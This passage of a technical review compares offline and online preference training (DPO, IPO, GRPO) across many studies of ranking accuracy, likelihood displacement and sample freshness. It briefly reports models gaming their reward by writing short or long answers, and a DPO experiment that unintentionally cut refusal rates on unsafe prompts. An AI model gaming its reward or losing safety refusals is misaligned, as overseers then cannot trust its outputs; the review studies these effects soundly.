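*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* tests whether the policy gives the winner a higher probability than the loser, without comparing either probability to the SFT policy's. In the example above, if $y_1$ is the winner, the trained policy passes Tang and colleagues' test but fails this one, because it still gives $y_2$ a much higher probability.

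By this measure, well-known models such as Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on most of the common preference datasets. Four such models scored only 40–42% on the AlpacaFarm validation data. Winning responses tend to be longer, and longer responses have lower probabilities, but dividing by length raised the scores only to 53–54%. By the paper's calculations, most of these models would have scored above 90% if they had perfectly optimized their training objectives on accurate preference data.

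DPO seldom corrected a wrong ranking. The researchers trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's preference data and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, when the loss on held-out data was lowest, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the starting model ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement in the loss came from pairs that were already ranked correctly.

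The cause lies in the starting probabilities. Let

$$c=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y_w\mid x)},$$

which is positive when the SFT policy favours the loser. The trained policy ranks the pair correctly only if its margin reaches $c$, and for DPO this means a loss no higher than $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. Training starts from a loss of 0.69. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss must fall to 0.31 if $c=10$ and to 0.05 if $c=30$. IPO is stricter still, because with the same $\beta$ its target margin is 5. If the SFT policy favours the loser by more than that, a policy that fits the pair perfectly still ranks it wrongly. Gaps of this size are easy to reach when log-probabilities add up over a hundred tokens.

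The paper also compared ranking accuracy with win rate, which GPT-4 judged from a Pythia 2.8B policy's answers to 500 training prompts. Early in DPO training, the two rose together. As the model's weights moved further from their starting values, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on held-out pairs was still improving. This supports DeepMind's claim that classification accuracy doesn't predict quality of text, but only for policies that have moved some distance from the SFT policy. It also shows how the two measures can be closely related at each stage of a run but have little correlation across the whole run. The two studies measure accuracy differently, so this may not be what happened in DeepMind's runs.

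### The same model with two kinds of reward

Tang and colleagues suspected that a policy is a poor classifier because its classification depends on the probabilities it assigns to two whole responses, while their preference model takes both responses together and outputs one number. They suggested a fairer comparison with a reward model that scores one response at a time. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison between two kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model adds a small output layer that turns the language model's internal representation of a response into a score. An implicit reward model uses $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{sft}})$ as the score, as DPO does. The paper trains both kinds with the same loss on the same data, starting from the same six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table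 shows average accuracies.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
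| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models beat the implicit ones by more than ten points on held-out chat data, so letting a separate model read both responses doesn't fully explain DeepMind's finding that it judges better than a policy. But the implicit models did better when the test moved from chat to mathematics and code.

Razin and colleagues trace the difference to wording. Updating an explicit reward model mainly affects responses whose internal representations resemble those in the training pair, and such representations tend to reflect meaning. The effect of updating an implicit reward model also depends on the exact tokens, so raising the reward of one sentence can lower the reward of another with the same meaning. In a small test, the researchers trained both kinds of model to prefer four statements of agreement to four of disagreement. Both classified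 the original statements perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still got every pair right, but the implicit models got about 2% right.

This may also help explain why offline policies generate poor text. A good new response will usually differ in wording from the preferred responses in the dataset, and an offline policy may have learned to favour their wording more than their meaning. Razin and colleagues suggest that reliance on token-level cues may be one reason DPO does worse than RLHF, but in these tests they measured only accuracy, not the quality of the text the policies generated.

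Another of their experiments compared classification with generation. They gave Pythia-1B descriptions of graphs (points joined by lines) and trained it to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes that visit every point once. The policy classified new pairs with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model. When asked to write a cycle, it never produced a correct one, even for graphs it had trained on.

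This is possible because, by a theorem in the same paper, a policy can separate every correct response from every incorrect one by a reward of $\delta$ while its chance of writing a correct response grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.5$, the log-ratios differ by 5 and the factor is 148. If the starting policy wrote a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy could classify perfectly and still need almost seven billion attempts on average to write one.

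This result is the clearest support for DeepMind's reading, although it comes from an artificial task that the starting model could hardly do. Razin and colleagues use it to reject the idea that policies classify badly because they must also learn to generate. They leave open another explanation, that RLHF produces better text than DPO because learning to judge text is easier than learning to generate it. That is a separate argument and belongs with the mathematical explanations of the gap.

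### Winning responses that become less likely

A policy can also become a better classifier by making good responses less likely. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The dataset ranks A above B and doesn't include C.

| Response | Probability before | Probability after | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (winner) | 0.40 | 0.20 | $-0.69$ |
| B (loser) | 0.40 | 0.05 | $-2.08$ |
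| C (absent from the data) | 0.20 | 0.75 | $+1.32$ |

The margin between A and B has risen from 0 to $\ln 4\approx 1.39$, so the policy now classifies the pair correctly. With $\beta=0.1$, the IPO loss has fallen from 25 to about 13 and the DPO loss from 0.69 to 0.63. But the policy now produces A half as often as before, and three quarters of its answers are C, which nobody has judged.

In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the average log-probability of the fixed dataset's winning responses fell below its starting value in every kind of run, and furthest in the offline runs. They conclude that offline IPO doesn't work like supervised fine-tuning on the winners with a push away from the losers. Many of their offline policies still improved on the SFT policy, so the improvement must have come less directly, through responses outside the dataset.

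Some of this fall follows from the arithmetic of probabilities. If both responses in a pair are typical samples from the SFT policy, as Tang and colleagues assume for their fixed dataset, then averaging over pairs gives

$$\text{average log-ratio of winners}=\frac{\bar m}{2}-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{sft}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

where $\bar m$ is the average margin and the KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in the RLHF penalty. At IPO's target margin of 5, the winners' average must fall once this divergence exceeds 2.5. A policy that moves far enough from its starting point will make the old winners less likely, whether or not its new responses are better. That is why the same fall in an online run is no sign of failure. The quality of the responses that gain probability matters more.

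With on-policy sampling, a judge compares those responses. At the start, two independent samples from the policy in the table would pair C with A 16% of the time, so the judge would start comparing C with A straight away. If C somehow reached a probability of 0.75, both samples would be C in 56% of pairs, which would teach the policy nothing, but C would face A or B in another 38%. If the judge ranked C below A, the updates would move probability back towards A, and if C won, its rise would be justified. But if the proxy wrongly prefers C, online training makes C even more common.

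### Where the probability goes

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the fall in the winners' probability *likelihood displacement*. It is benign if the responses that become more likely are about as good as the winner, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Researchers found that displacement, in which the preferred answer loses probability during training, can occur with short responses and little data. They used DPO to train small models on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one token each for the preferred and rejected answers. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but most of the notable increases were in other spellings of "yes". When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that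 of "Yes" rose. Averaged over ten prompts, the preferred answer's probability fell by at least 0.21 at its lowest point in every setting they report. IPO gave similar results.

Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely, as a simplified calculation shows. A language model represents each token as a vector and scores it by how well this vector matches the model's internal state. Suppose the vectors have a single dimension, agreement, with "Yes" at $+1.0$, "No" at $-1.0$ and "Never" at $-1.2$. Training moves the internal state in the direction of the winner's vector minus the loser's, $-1.0-(-1.2)=+0.2$. Moving the state by this amount changes the scores by $+0.20$ for "Yes", $-0.20$ for "No" and $-0.24$ for "Never". "No" gains on "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" gains on both. The more alike the winner and loser are, the more the difference between their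 vectors can point towards a third response.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure this likeness with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $S_w$ and $S_l$ be the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the winner and the loser. The score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle S_w,S_l\rangle-\lVert S_w\rVert^2.$$

"Unintentional Unalignment" ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, which measures how similar a model's hidden representations of the two responses are, and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. In groups with high scores, the preferred responses became less likely during training, an effect called likelihood displacement. The drop was larger at higher scores, and in groups with low scores the preferred responses became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which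 earlier researchers had proposed as a warning sign, didn't predict displacement. Two samples from the same well-trained policy probably have similar representations, so displacement may have contributed to the poor results of DeepMind's test with high-quality pairs, but nobody has measured the CHES scores of those pairs.

Razin and colleagues' largest experiment qualifies the claim that a model's own samples prevent the problem. They sampled two responses per unsafe prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from Gemma-2B-IT, ranked refusals above compliant answers, and used a reward model to break ties. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma, although the training was meant only to teach the models to refuse.

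Every pair came from the model itself, but the researchers collected them once and then kept them fixed. If they had kept sampling during training, the new harmful answers would have appeared among the samples, and an accurate judge would have preferred refusals. The experiment therefore fits DeepMind's view that the data must follow the policy during training, and it shows that starting with the model's own responses isn't enough. It fits less well with DeepMind's finding that closeness matters more than contrast. There was no such drop after training on human-labelled responses from a varied set of other models, or after training on only the 5% of the model's own pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop, but filtering raised the refusal rate more.

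### Pushing down unlikely responses

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) give another explanation for why the winners' probability falls when off-policy DPO runs for too long. The part of the update that lowers the loser's probability causes what they call the *squeezing effect*, which is strongest when the loser is already unlikely.

The effect shows up in a single next-token prediction. A gradient step of size $\eta$ that lowers the log-probability of a losing token raises the score of every other token $i$ by $\eta p_i$, where $p_i$ is that token's current probability. The most likely of these other tokens therefore gains the most. The table gives an example with four tokens and $\eta=1$.

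| Token | Before | After a step against S | After a step against P |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| Q | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| R | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| S | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

A step against the common token P makes every alternative more likely. A step against the rare token S takes less than one point from S and about nine from Q and R, and P gains all of it. If Q was part of a good response, that response becomes less likely. The part of the DPO update that raises the preferred response would cancel this side effect if both responses continued from exactly the same text. But two long responses usually diverge within their first few words, so the two parts of the update then apply after different text.

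Online training draws its losing responses from the current policy's outputs, so the policy usually gives them a fairly high probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that develops the same framework, gives this as a reason why on-policy DPO tends to do better. For offline training, it proposes including the losing responses in supervised fine-tuning so that they are less unlikely when DPO begins. In its experiments, other responses then lost probability more slowly.

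Tang and colleagues had already fine-tuned their SFT policy on both winners and losers, yet the winners' probabilities still fell most in offline training. The benefit of that fine-tuning probably fades because offline training keeps lowering the probability of the same losers after they have become rare. Online training stops doing this because it no longer samples them.

Other researchers blame the update itself, which suggests that offline training could avoid some of the damage. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images as well as text, finds that squeezing occurs when the loser is an "easy negative". The loss on such a pair is already small, but the part of the gradient that pushes the loser down can remain disproportionately large. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes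 squeezing to the same push, which makes prediction errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply. It applies an existing optimization method that penalizes steep curvature, and its analysis indicates that this weakens squeezing without new samples.

Squeezing can't account for the whole gap that Tang and colleagues measured, because the best-of-2 loss never lowers a loser's probability, and online training with that loss still won on two of three datasets. Training without lowering losers could also make the model generalize worse. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits the DPO update into the part that raises winners and the part that lowers losers, and follows their effects through training. At first, the part that lowers losers worked against the direction in which the model eventually moved. Later it helped shape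 the model's behaviour on data unlike its training set, and the paper suggests that this may be one reason DPO generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning.

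## Experiments outside DeepMind: confirmations and exceptions

Two other groups reached similar results in the spring of 2024. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues) found that offline DPO performed worse than PPO, which learns from the current policy's responses. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues) found that sampling from the current policy usually helped, but helped less when the best responses were already in the offline data.

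Such comparisons don't always give both methods the same information. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, point out that some studies, including Tajwar and colleagues', used preference models trained on much more data than the offline policy saw. The online policy would then be expected to do better. In several later experiments, both methods use the same judge, and the results are more mixed.

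### How old the samples can be

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta ran a version of the comparison missing from Guo and colleagues' study, using the same judge for old and fresh responses. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One copy of the model wrote responses while a second copy learned from them, and every $s$ training steps the researchers copied the second copy's weights into the first. With $s=1$, training is fully online. In the offline run, they never updated the writing copy, so all the responses came from the starting model. They call the settings between these two semi-online.

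This design removes the initial shift between the data and the policy, because even the offline run learns from the model's own responses. Any gap between the offline and online runs comes from drift that builds up during training.

The researchers tested two tasks. In mathematics, a program compared each final answer with a reference answer, and DPO trained the model on a random correct response paired with a random incorrect one. For general chat, they took 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. A reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored several responses to each prompt, and DPO trained the model on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The researchers also ran Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt.

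| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | Too unstable | Too unstable |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | Not tested | Not tested | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
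| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

The first two columns give the percentage of mathematics problems solved. The other two give chat scores. An older GPT-4 model judged the AlpacaEval responses, and GPT-4o judged those for Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 5 points on MATH-500, 12 on Arena-Hard and 30 on AlpacaEval. The standard errors on MATH-500 are between 1.1 and 1.6 points, too large to rank the online and semi-online runs against each other, but all of them are clearly above the offline run. On AMC23, another mathematics test, online DPO scored 32.9 and offline DPO 28.8, a difference within the margin of error.

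The chat experiment isolates the effect of fresh samples better than the mathematics one, because all its runs kept the reference policy fixed. In mathematics, the online and semi-online DPO runs updated the reference policy during training while offline DPO kept it fixed, so fresh samples weren't the only difference between them. The GRPO run also kept it fixed, but GRPO uses a different loss. In the chat experiment, however, the reward model favours long answers, and the online policies learned to write them. Lanchantin and colleagues chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward, and the AlpacaEval scores also correct for length, but length may still explain part of the advantage.

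In mathematics, the model could learn from samples up to 100 steps old with no visible loss. At 64 prompts per step, this meant 6,400 prompts between updates to the model generating the samples. In chat, the same interval made training unstable, and even ten steps may have been too many. With an interval of ten steps ($s=10$), DPO kept 95% of the online advantage on AlpacaEval but only 39% on Arena-Hard. Lanchantin and colleagues describe semi-online and online training as performing similarly, which fits the AlpacaEval result much better than the Arena-Hard result. With $s=5$, the Arena-Hard score was almost as high as with fully online training.

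Tang and colleagues had found the same pattern when they shuffled their online data to different degrees. Performance held until the shuffling passed a certain level, then dropped. That level probably depends on how fast the policy changes. The chat runs used a $\beta$ of 0.01 and the mathematics runs used 0.1, so the chat policy was freer to move away from its starting point, and its old samples would have gone out of date sooner.

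This tolerance matters for asynchronous RLHF, in which some machines generate responses while others train the policy. In strictly online training, each set of machines has to wait for the other at every step. If slightly old samples are good enough, the generating machines can work ahead, and the possible time saving grows with $s$. Lanchantin and colleagues expect the benefit to be greatest for large models, where generating text takes the most compute, and for agents that take a long time to finish a task. They also describe an earlier study, *BPO* (2024), in which semi-online DPO could beat fully online DPO if the reference policy was updated more often. That study covered only tasks without checkable answers and needed several sets of add-on weights to keep training stable.

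Algorithms differ in how well theory supports their use of old samples. PPO corrects for old samples by weighting each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the older policy. The proof for this correction assumes a separate estimate of how good each token is, but GRPO gives one score to the whole response, so Lanchantin and colleagues ran GRPO only with fresh samples. DPO does not require the responses to come from a particular source, so it is easier to run semi-online.

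Training on fresh samples also caused problems. In mathematics, the model's choice of the next token became much less varied in all the online and semi-online runs, and adding a loss term that rewards variety didn't reliably prevent this. In an online DPO run on mathematics with a fixed reference policy, the answers got shorter until performance fell. The policy apparently learned to write short answers rather than correct ones, because short answers were more likely to be correct at the start of training.

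The gains also depended on what the judge measured. Online training on chat alone cut the MATH-500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on chat and mathematics together raised it to 57.3, close to the result of training on mathematics alone.

### A protein model with a limited budget

The size of the advantage can depend on the number of judgments available, as an experiment on protein structures shows. In *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget*, Kalisz, Simons and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Boltz-2, a model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Boltz-2 is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, so they used a version of DPO that estimates probabilities from the model's training loss.

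The judge, or oracle, compared each predicted structure of the protein calmodulin with its known structure. The maximum score is 1, and a score above 0.5 means the two structures have the same overall fold. The researchers allowed each method a fixed number of oracle calls. Offline DPO used all its calls on structures from the starting model, formed preference pairs once and trained until it converged. Online DPO divided its calls among the training epochs and sampled structures from the latest model in each epoch.

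With 100 calls, the two methods performed almost equally. With 1,000, the online version reached a mean score of 0.708, while the offline version stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. Offline training scored lower than the simplest alternative, keeping the best tenth of the untrained model's samples, which averaged about 0.60.

Too little computation can't explain the offline result, because an offline run at the largest budget took almost 22 hours and an online run only about an hour and a half. Errors in a proxy measure can't explain it either, because the oracle measured exactly what the researchers wanted to improve. But Kalisz and colleagues also reset the reference model to the current model at the start of each online epoch, which let the online version move further from Boltz-2's original behaviour. They attribute the gain mainly to fresh sampling, though their design can't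 separate its effect from that of the resets.

The result also comes from one protein and few runs. The paper describes five runs per setting, but its table of computing costs lists only four online and three offline runs at the largest budget. A search method that left the model's weights unchanged made better use of the oracle than DPO, scoring about 0.81.

### Models that learn more from other models' responses

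In Sun and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained more from its own responses, while Zephyr-7B gained more from the stored responses in UltraFeedback. Measured by gains on AlpacaEval 2.0, on-policy data was 3 times as effective as static data for Llama-3 and 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. Both kinds of pairs had the same judge, so a better judge can't explain either result.

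Sun and colleagues use "on-policy" more loosely than DeepMind did. They sampled responses before each of two rounds of training and kept them fixed during the round. Their experiments are therefore better evidence about which data source is best at the start of a round than about sampling at every step.

The order of the two sources mattered a great deal. Zephyr reached 33.28 when it trained on UltraFeedback and then on its own responses, but only 22.22 in the reverse order. With two rounds on its own responses, it reached 19.16. Llama-3 did best with two rounds on its own responses, reaching 44.52.

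The order that worked best for Zephyr fits Sun and colleagues' two-stage account, in which a model needs varied examples first and high-quality ones later. They argue that early on, the model's own samples seldom include a very good response. To separate the effects of variety and quality from the effect of who wrote the data, they added a third dataset, with responses written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct rather than Zephyr. These responses were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied.

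| Source of the pairs | Zephyr's gain after supervised fine-tuning only | Zephyr's gain after a round of UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 12.65 | 3.00 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.41 | 8.55 |
| Zephyr itself | 5.58 | 12.51 |

Like Zephyr's own responses, the third dataset helped less than UltraFeedback in the first round and more in the second, which supports the idea that the value of the data depends on the model's stage. Some of UltraFeedback's decline may come only from training on the same kind of data a second time, but that can't explain why the other two sources became more useful.

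In the second round, Zephyr's own pairs gave a larger gain than Llama-3's only after win rates were corrected for length. The uncorrected win rates were 36.85% for Zephyr's pairs and 37.03% for Llama-3's. The corrected result looks like a separate benefit from the pairs' closeness to the model.

Sun and colleagues also give a test for which stage a model is in. For each prompt, the preference model compares each of two responses from the model with each of two stored responses. If the model's responses win more than half of the comparisons across all prompts, the model is in the second stage and should train on its own samples. Llama-3's responses won 62% at the start. Zephyr's won 40% before the UltraFeedback round and 66% after it, while those of Phi-2, a smaller model, never won more than 25%.

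The test recommends training on whichever source's responses the judge prefers. That was the wrong choice for Zephyr after it had trained for a round on its own responses. Zephyr's responses won 58% of the match-ups against UltraFeedback's, but Zephyr then gained 8.52 points from training on UltraFeedback and only 5.46 from training on its own responses. When Sun and colleagues corrected for length, Zephyr's responses won only 46%, so the judge had probably preferred them because they were longer.

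The same pattern appeared in a small Qwen model. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 5.41 to 7.24 with UltraFeedback and fell to 4.85 with its own responses. Pythia-6.9B got worse with either source, but its scores were all below 3, too low for a useful comparison. Results with the SLiC loss in place of DPO mostly followed the same pattern, with one exception. Training on UltraFeedback and then on its own responses lowered Llama-3's score from 24.59 to 12.66, whereas the same sequence with DPO had raised it to 40.57.

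By this test, Tang and colleagues' SFT policy probably started near the boundary between the stages, because it had learned from the stored responses. Its samples would then have become better than those responses as online training improved the policy.

### Distilling the preference model

Zhang and colleagues think much of the gap comes instead from the separate preference model that judges the samples, and that offline training could use such a model too.

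To test this, they relabelled pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with a 7-billion-parameter golden reward model, much as Tang and colleagues had done. The policy was Pythia-2.8B. They fitted a preference model of the same size to the same pairs, starting from the same SFT checkpoint, and compared offline DPO with iterative DPO. The iterative version ran for three rounds, each using a third of the prompts. In each round, the policy generated eight responses per prompt, the preference model selected the best and the worst, and they trained the policy on those two with DPO.

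The separate preference model estimated the golden model's preference probabilities more accurately than a DPO policy did, and was better at finding the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses. One reason may be that a DPO policy can fit noise more easily. When Zhang and colleagues flipped labels at random, the policy could memorize them completely, while the separate model's accuracy stayed at chance.

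Their method, Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization (DP3O), passes this knowledge to an offline policy. The preference model first estimates the probability $\hat p$ that each recorded winner really is the better response. The policy then trains on the fixed pairs with the loss

$$\ell_{\text{DP3O}}=-q\log\sigma(\beta m)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-\beta m),\qquad q=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\hat p.$$

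With $\alpha=1$ this is ordinary DPO, which treats every recorded winner as certain. A smaller $\alpha$ gives more weight to the preference model. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta m)=q$, so each pair gets its own finite target margin. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, a close comparison with $\hat p=0.6$ gives $q=0.8$ and a target of about 14, while a clear win with $\hat p=0.9$ gives $q=0.95$ and a target of about 29.

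The golden reward model then compared each policy's responses with those of the starting model and with the preferred responses in the dataset.

| Method | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against preferred responses | Average | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 78.62% | 47.90% | 63.26% | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 82.65% | 53.24% | 67.95% | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO | 84.30% | 61.09% | 72.69% | 2.67 |

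On average, DP3O closed only half of the gap to iterative DPO, and only 40% when compared against the preferred responses, although Zhang and colleagues call the two methods' performance comparable. The remaining difference may come from fresh responses, the greater contrast between the best and worst of eight responses, or both.

The half of the gap that DP3O closed seems to depend on the preference model's probability for each pair. Two methods that softened every label by the same amount did worse than ordinary DPO, with averages of 54.67% and 58.30%. Performance also fell when the probabilities came from a DPO policy instead of the separate preference model. Afzali and colleagues found a similar benefit from using information about how clear a preference is. In their offline experiments, a larger model learned more from the 30% of pairs about which a small judge was most confident than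 from human labels on all the pairs.

DeepMind's shuffled online dataset limits this explanation. A separate preference model labelled every pair in it, yet policies trained on it offline still trailed online training on most tasks, so the labels alone were not enough to match online training. But those labels recorded only the winner of each pair, and DP3O also uses the preference probability, so the shuffled runs don't rule out a gain from distillation. That gain might have been smaller in DeepMind's experiments, because IPO already gives every pair a finite target margin and part of DP3O's benefit may come from replacing DPO's unlimited one. A more direct test would be to train on the shuffled dataset with soft labels and measure how much of the gap with online training remained.

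Zhang and colleagues accept that online training probably owes part of its advantage to the model learning from its own samples. But they show that comparing offline training on hard labels with online training that uses a preference model can overstate how much the model's own samples contribute.

The experiments also show that the advantage of training on a model's own samples can disappear quickly when the judge is poor. In these experiments, 30% or 45% of the preferences were flipped before the preference model and the policies were trained.

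| Share of preferences flipped | Offline DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.26% | 67.95% | 72.69% |
| 30% | 49.13% | 59.60% | 54.40% |
| 45% | 37.62% | 39.89% | 11.33% |

With 30% of labels flipped, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO but lost to DP3O. With 45% flipped, it won only 16.76% of comparisons with the starting model and got worse with every round. The same mistakes can build up in iterative training because the policy uses a badly trained judge to choose its responses in each round, whereas an offline policy learns from bad labels within a fixed set of pairs.

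DP3O's gains over DPO were modest on larger models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, DP3O scored 17.6 with Mistral-7B, compared with 15.1 for DPO, and 19.3 with Llama-3-8B, compared with 18.2 for DPO.

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) changes the losses of DPO, GRPO and a related method to mimic the way people misjudge probabilities. It claims that the new versions, trained on offline data, can match online training and run up to six times faster. That claim would need independent confirmation before it could count against the gaps measured here.

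### Research agents and expensive samples

Sampling is much slower and more expensive when a model has to act before it can answer. A deep research agent searches the web, reads pages and decides what to look up next, often over ten or more steps. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that 50 steps of online GRPO training for an 8-billion-parameter agent used about $350 of search services, and each training step took 20 to 30 minutes. Large batches of searches could also exceed the providers' usage limits.

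OffSeeker is a research agent trained offline from Qwen3-8B. It was first fine-tuned on 33,000 successful research sessions by proprietary models. The fine-tuned agent then attempted each task several times, another language model scored the attempts, and the agent was trained with DPO on about 21,000 pairs of good and bad attempts. As in Meta's offline run, the model generated these attempts itself before DPO began.

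OffSeeker scored 26.6 on the Chinese version of BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches. The 32-billion-parameter WebSailor agent, which was trained partly online, scored 25.5. WebExplorer-8B, an agent of OffSeeker's size that also had online training, scored 31.8. OffSeeker and WebExplorer-8B each led the other on three of the six benchmarks.

These scores show that offline training can produce a competitive agent, but not how much online training would have added to OffSeeker, because the agents differ in their starting models, training tasks and tools. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is the same agent before and after online training, and those results vary. Online reinforcement learning raised the 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-v2's score on the Chinese BrowseComp from 28.3 to 44.1, while DeepDive-9B's fell slightly, from 15.7 to 15.1.

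Most of OffSeeker's ability seems to come from imitating stronger agents, since DPO added only 1.0 to 3.9 points across the six benchmarks. Offline training also saves less money than Zhou and colleagues' estimate suggests. They put the cost of search services during training at zero, but the agents that produced the training sessions had to search the live web. Offline training still has the advantage that developers pay for those searches once and others can reuse the sessions, which Zhou and colleagues have released.

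### Where online training wins

These results differ most clearly by how accurately the judge scored new responses. The mathematics checker and the protein oracle remain accurate however much the model changes, and online training won in both settings, provided there were enough protein samples. A learned judge can also work well, as Meta's chat experiment shows, but with Zhang and colleagues' noisy labels, iterative training went from the best method to the worst. Guo and colleagues' results with their weakest annotator also suggest that the judge's quality matters.

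When a model's own samples become useful depends on the starting model. A model gains more by learning first from stored responses if they are much better than anything it usually writes, as they were for Zephyr and probably for the early OffSeeker. Zephyr's results show that this advantage can reverse after a single round, so we can't conclude that stored data will keep working better just because it works better for a weak model.

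Fresh sampling can help only if the budget is large enough for the model to change and then learn from its new outputs. One hundred oracle calls were too few in the protein study. For research agents, spending the same money on a reusable set of strong examples might help more, although none of these experiments compares the two approaches at equal cost.

How fresh the samples must be may depend on the type of task. Meta's mathematics runs did no worse with samples up to 100 steps old, while its chat runs needed much fresher samples. But the researchers also changed the training settings between the two, which may explain the difference as much as the tasks do.

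The setup of Tang and colleagues' simulation favoured online training in most of these respects. Their policy could already write responses like the stored ones, their proxy learned from a golden model's consistent labels, and they left the compute needed for sampling out of the comparison. Their result is more useful to developers who have a reliable judge and enough compute to sample than to those starting with a weak model or noisy preferences.

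## Mathematical explanations of the gap

IPO has a formula for the policy that training should produce. DeepMind's offline runs didn't behave as Tang and colleagues expected from that formula, and they blamed one of its assumptions. Other theoretical work, published before and after their paper, points to how well the data cover the policy, the difference between judging and writing responses, and the changing opponent in online training.

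### The policy that offline IPO should find

The formula for the ideal IPO policy, which came up earlier, holds if $\mu$, the policy that wrote the stored pairs, gives every possible response some probability and training minimises the loss perfectly:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{sft}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{p(y\succ\mu\mid x)}{\beta}\right).$$

To see where this comes from, write $g(y)$ for the log-ratio $\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y\mid x)}$. If $\mu$ writes the two responses in each pair independently, the average IPO loss equals, apart from a constant,

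$$2\,\mathrm{Var}_\mu\big[g(y)\big]-\frac{4}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_\mu\big[g(y),\,p(y\succ\mu\mid x)\big].$$

The variance term penalises any spread in the log-ratios, and the covariance term rewards spread that follows the responses' win rates against $\mu$. The two terms balance when $g(y)$ equals $p(y\succ\mu\mid x)/\beta$ plus a constant, which is the formula above.

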